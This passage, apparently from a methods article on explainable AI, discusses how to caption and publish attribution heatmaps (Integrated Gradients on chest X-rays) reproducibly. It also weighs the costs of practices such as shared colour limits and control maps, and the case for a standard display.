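> The maps show Integrated Gradients scores for the "pneumonia" logit of a ResNet-50. We drew three chest X-rays at random from the 200 test images that the model correctly labelled as pneumonia. Red pixels raise the logit relative to a blurred copy of the image, blue pixels lower it and white pixels have no effect. The colour scale runs from −0.02 to 0.02 in all panels, and scores outside that range get the end colours. The scores in the three panels add up to 4.1, 3.6 and 0.9. The lower row uses the same images and colour scale but a model with random weights. The X-rays are beside the maps, not under them. The repository contains the scores, plotting code and settings.

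The remaining details can go in a settings file:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | Weights file and its version |
| Baseline | Gaussian blur, σ = 30 pixels |
| Path | Straight line, 200 steps, slope taken in the middle of each step |
| Numerical error | Total within 1% of the change in the logit |
| Channels | Sum of the three scores, signs kept |
| Smoothing | None |
| Source of the limits | 99th percentile of absolute scores across all 200 images |
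| Colour map | Blue-white-red, with zero at white |
| Seeds | 7 for choosing the images, 1 for the random weights |
| Software | Package names and version numbers |

A second team could now redraw the figure exactly. If it had used a black baseline for its own model, it would know to recompute its scores with a blurred one before comparing. The totals show that the third prediction changed far less from its baseline than the other two, which would be hard to see if each panel had its own limits. The caption describes how the images were chosen, so readers know that the authors didn't pick the neatest maps and that the figure shows nothing about the model's mistakes.

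### What each practice fixes and costs

The new caption combines several practices that researchers could also adopt separately. The table adds three that apply to a whole study:

| Practice | Problem it addresses | Main cost | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores and plotting code | Differences in display | Storage, and privacy for medical data | Different outputs, baselines or methods |
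| Colour bar with the original scores | Colours with no scale | A little space | Colours mixed with a photograph |
| Shared limits across panels | Weak maps that look strong | Faint panels lose detail | Scores in different units |
| Control map from a randomised model | Patterns that come from the image or the architecture | One more map per image | Whether the real map is right |
| Reruns with new seeds or resampled data | Chance results that look like findings | Computing time | Errors that every run shares |
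| Several clustering settings with an agreement score | Groups that depend on one setting | Little extra computing | Which grouping is right |
| Common benchmark software | Different formulas for the same metric | Dependence on one package | Different settings |

Publishing the raw scores fixes the most problems for a modest amount of storage. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 scores, which take up 0.6 MB at four bytes each, so 20 printed heatmaps need 12 MB. A benchmark with 90 combinations of method and network and 1,000 photographs could need 54 GB, so researchers might publish only the scores behind the printed figures, along with code to generate the rest. They should save the scores before combining the colour channels, because that step is irreversible.

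Privacy is a harder problem because Integrated Gradients scores can contain a recognisable outline of the image. A hospital that can't release a scan may also be unable to release the scan's attribution scores. Its researchers could instead publish scores for a few public images, which would at least document how the heatmaps were displayed.

A colour bar and shared limits take almost no effort to add, so there is little reason to leave them out. If shared limits make one panel nearly blank, authors can add a second copy of that panel with its own limits and label it clearly.

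The control map should use the same color limits as the real one, since scaling them separately could make a nearly empty map look bright. Reporting only that a map passed is not enough, because the dispute over sanity checks showed that the result can depend on how signs are handled and which similarity measure is used. Studies should also publish the control's scores.

Reruns can take a long time, and a few of them are weaker evidence than they seem. If a feature ranks first in all of five runs, the true rate at which it ranks first could still be as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Twenty runs with the same result raise that lower limit to 86%. If one explanation takes ten seconds, 1,000 of them take about 2.8 hours, and 20 full reruns would take 56 hours. Rerunning a random sample of 50 inputs 20 times takes another 2.8 hours and gives a good idea of the variation.

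Researchers who test whether a result is stable should also say what they varied, because drawing new background rows for SHAP, resampling the prompts for a circuit and retraining the model each test a different kind of stability.

Trying other clustering settings takes little extra work because the maps already exist. Four settings give six pairs to compare with the adjusted Rand index. Publishing all six values would help because the average can hide one setting that disagrees with the rest. If three settings agree with each other at 0.9 but with the fourth at only 0.2, the average is 0.55, which readers could mistake for moderate agreement among all four.

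The same approach works for thresholds, where Karagoz and colleagues recommend showing how scores vary with the threshold. *More than just a heatmap*, a 2025 study of explanations for tumour images, gives its min-max formula and its default threshold of 0.5, and repeats the comparison with percentile cut-offs from 30% to 70% and with Otsu's method. The explanation methods ranked the same each time, so a reader who prefers one of the other cut-offs can still use the ranking.

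Shared software is not enough to make results comparable. Quantus, a toolkit that Sarpong and Commey recommend, gives researchers the same code for many metrics. But according to *Does Explainability Transfer?*, papers still report conflicting results because researchers set baselines and masking thresholds differently. Other teams need the benchmark's configuration files and per-image results more than the name of the package. Its researchers promise to release these files once a journal accepts the paper.

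### Should there be one standard display?

Researchers could go further and agree on a single way to draw attribution maps, such as a blue-white-red colour scale with zero at white and red for evidence in favour. Readers would then have to learn only one colour code, and a panel copied into a slide would keep its meaning. Software developers could achieve most of this by changing their default settings, since many users never change them. That may work better than a checklist, which relies on every author making an effort.

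The main objection is that people use heatmaps for different purposes. In the interviews by Boggust and colleagues, a computational biologist wanted maps that highlight as few features as possible, because colleagues had to interpret long chains of amino acids. A developer of attribution methods wanted to see every feature that affected the prediction, to avoid missing a spurious one. No single clipping limit would suit both. Lago and colleagues similarly distinguish developers, who want to find out why a model fails, from clinicians, who need to decide whether to rely on its output.

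If heatmaps all looked alike, readers could also assume the numbers are comparable when they are not. For example, a logit map and a probability map in the same colours would look like measurements of the same quantity.

A poor default could then become permanent. The radiologist in the same interviews worried that a software vendor might leave an important setting at an unsuitable value. Boggust and colleagues give the example of using a black baseline for X-rays, which would give black pixels a score of zero even though they can indicate a fracture. If a standard included such a choice, many papers could repeat the error, and it would be harder to notice because their results would agree.

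There is also too little evidence to choose the best colours. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a 2026 review, notes that clarity, colour palette and fit with workflow all affect how usable clinicians find explanations. The experiment by Labarta and colleagues, described earlier, did not establish which palette works best.

These objections are strong against a standard for the main figure but much weaker against one for an extra figure. Authors could design the main figure for their own question and add a reference panel to the supplement. The panel would keep the signs of the scores if the method produces them, put zero at the neutral colour, leave out the photograph, and print the original scores and their unit on the colour bar. A script could draw it from the published scores in seconds. If the field later found a better display, anyone could redraw the old scores,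 so a poor first choice would do little lasting harm.
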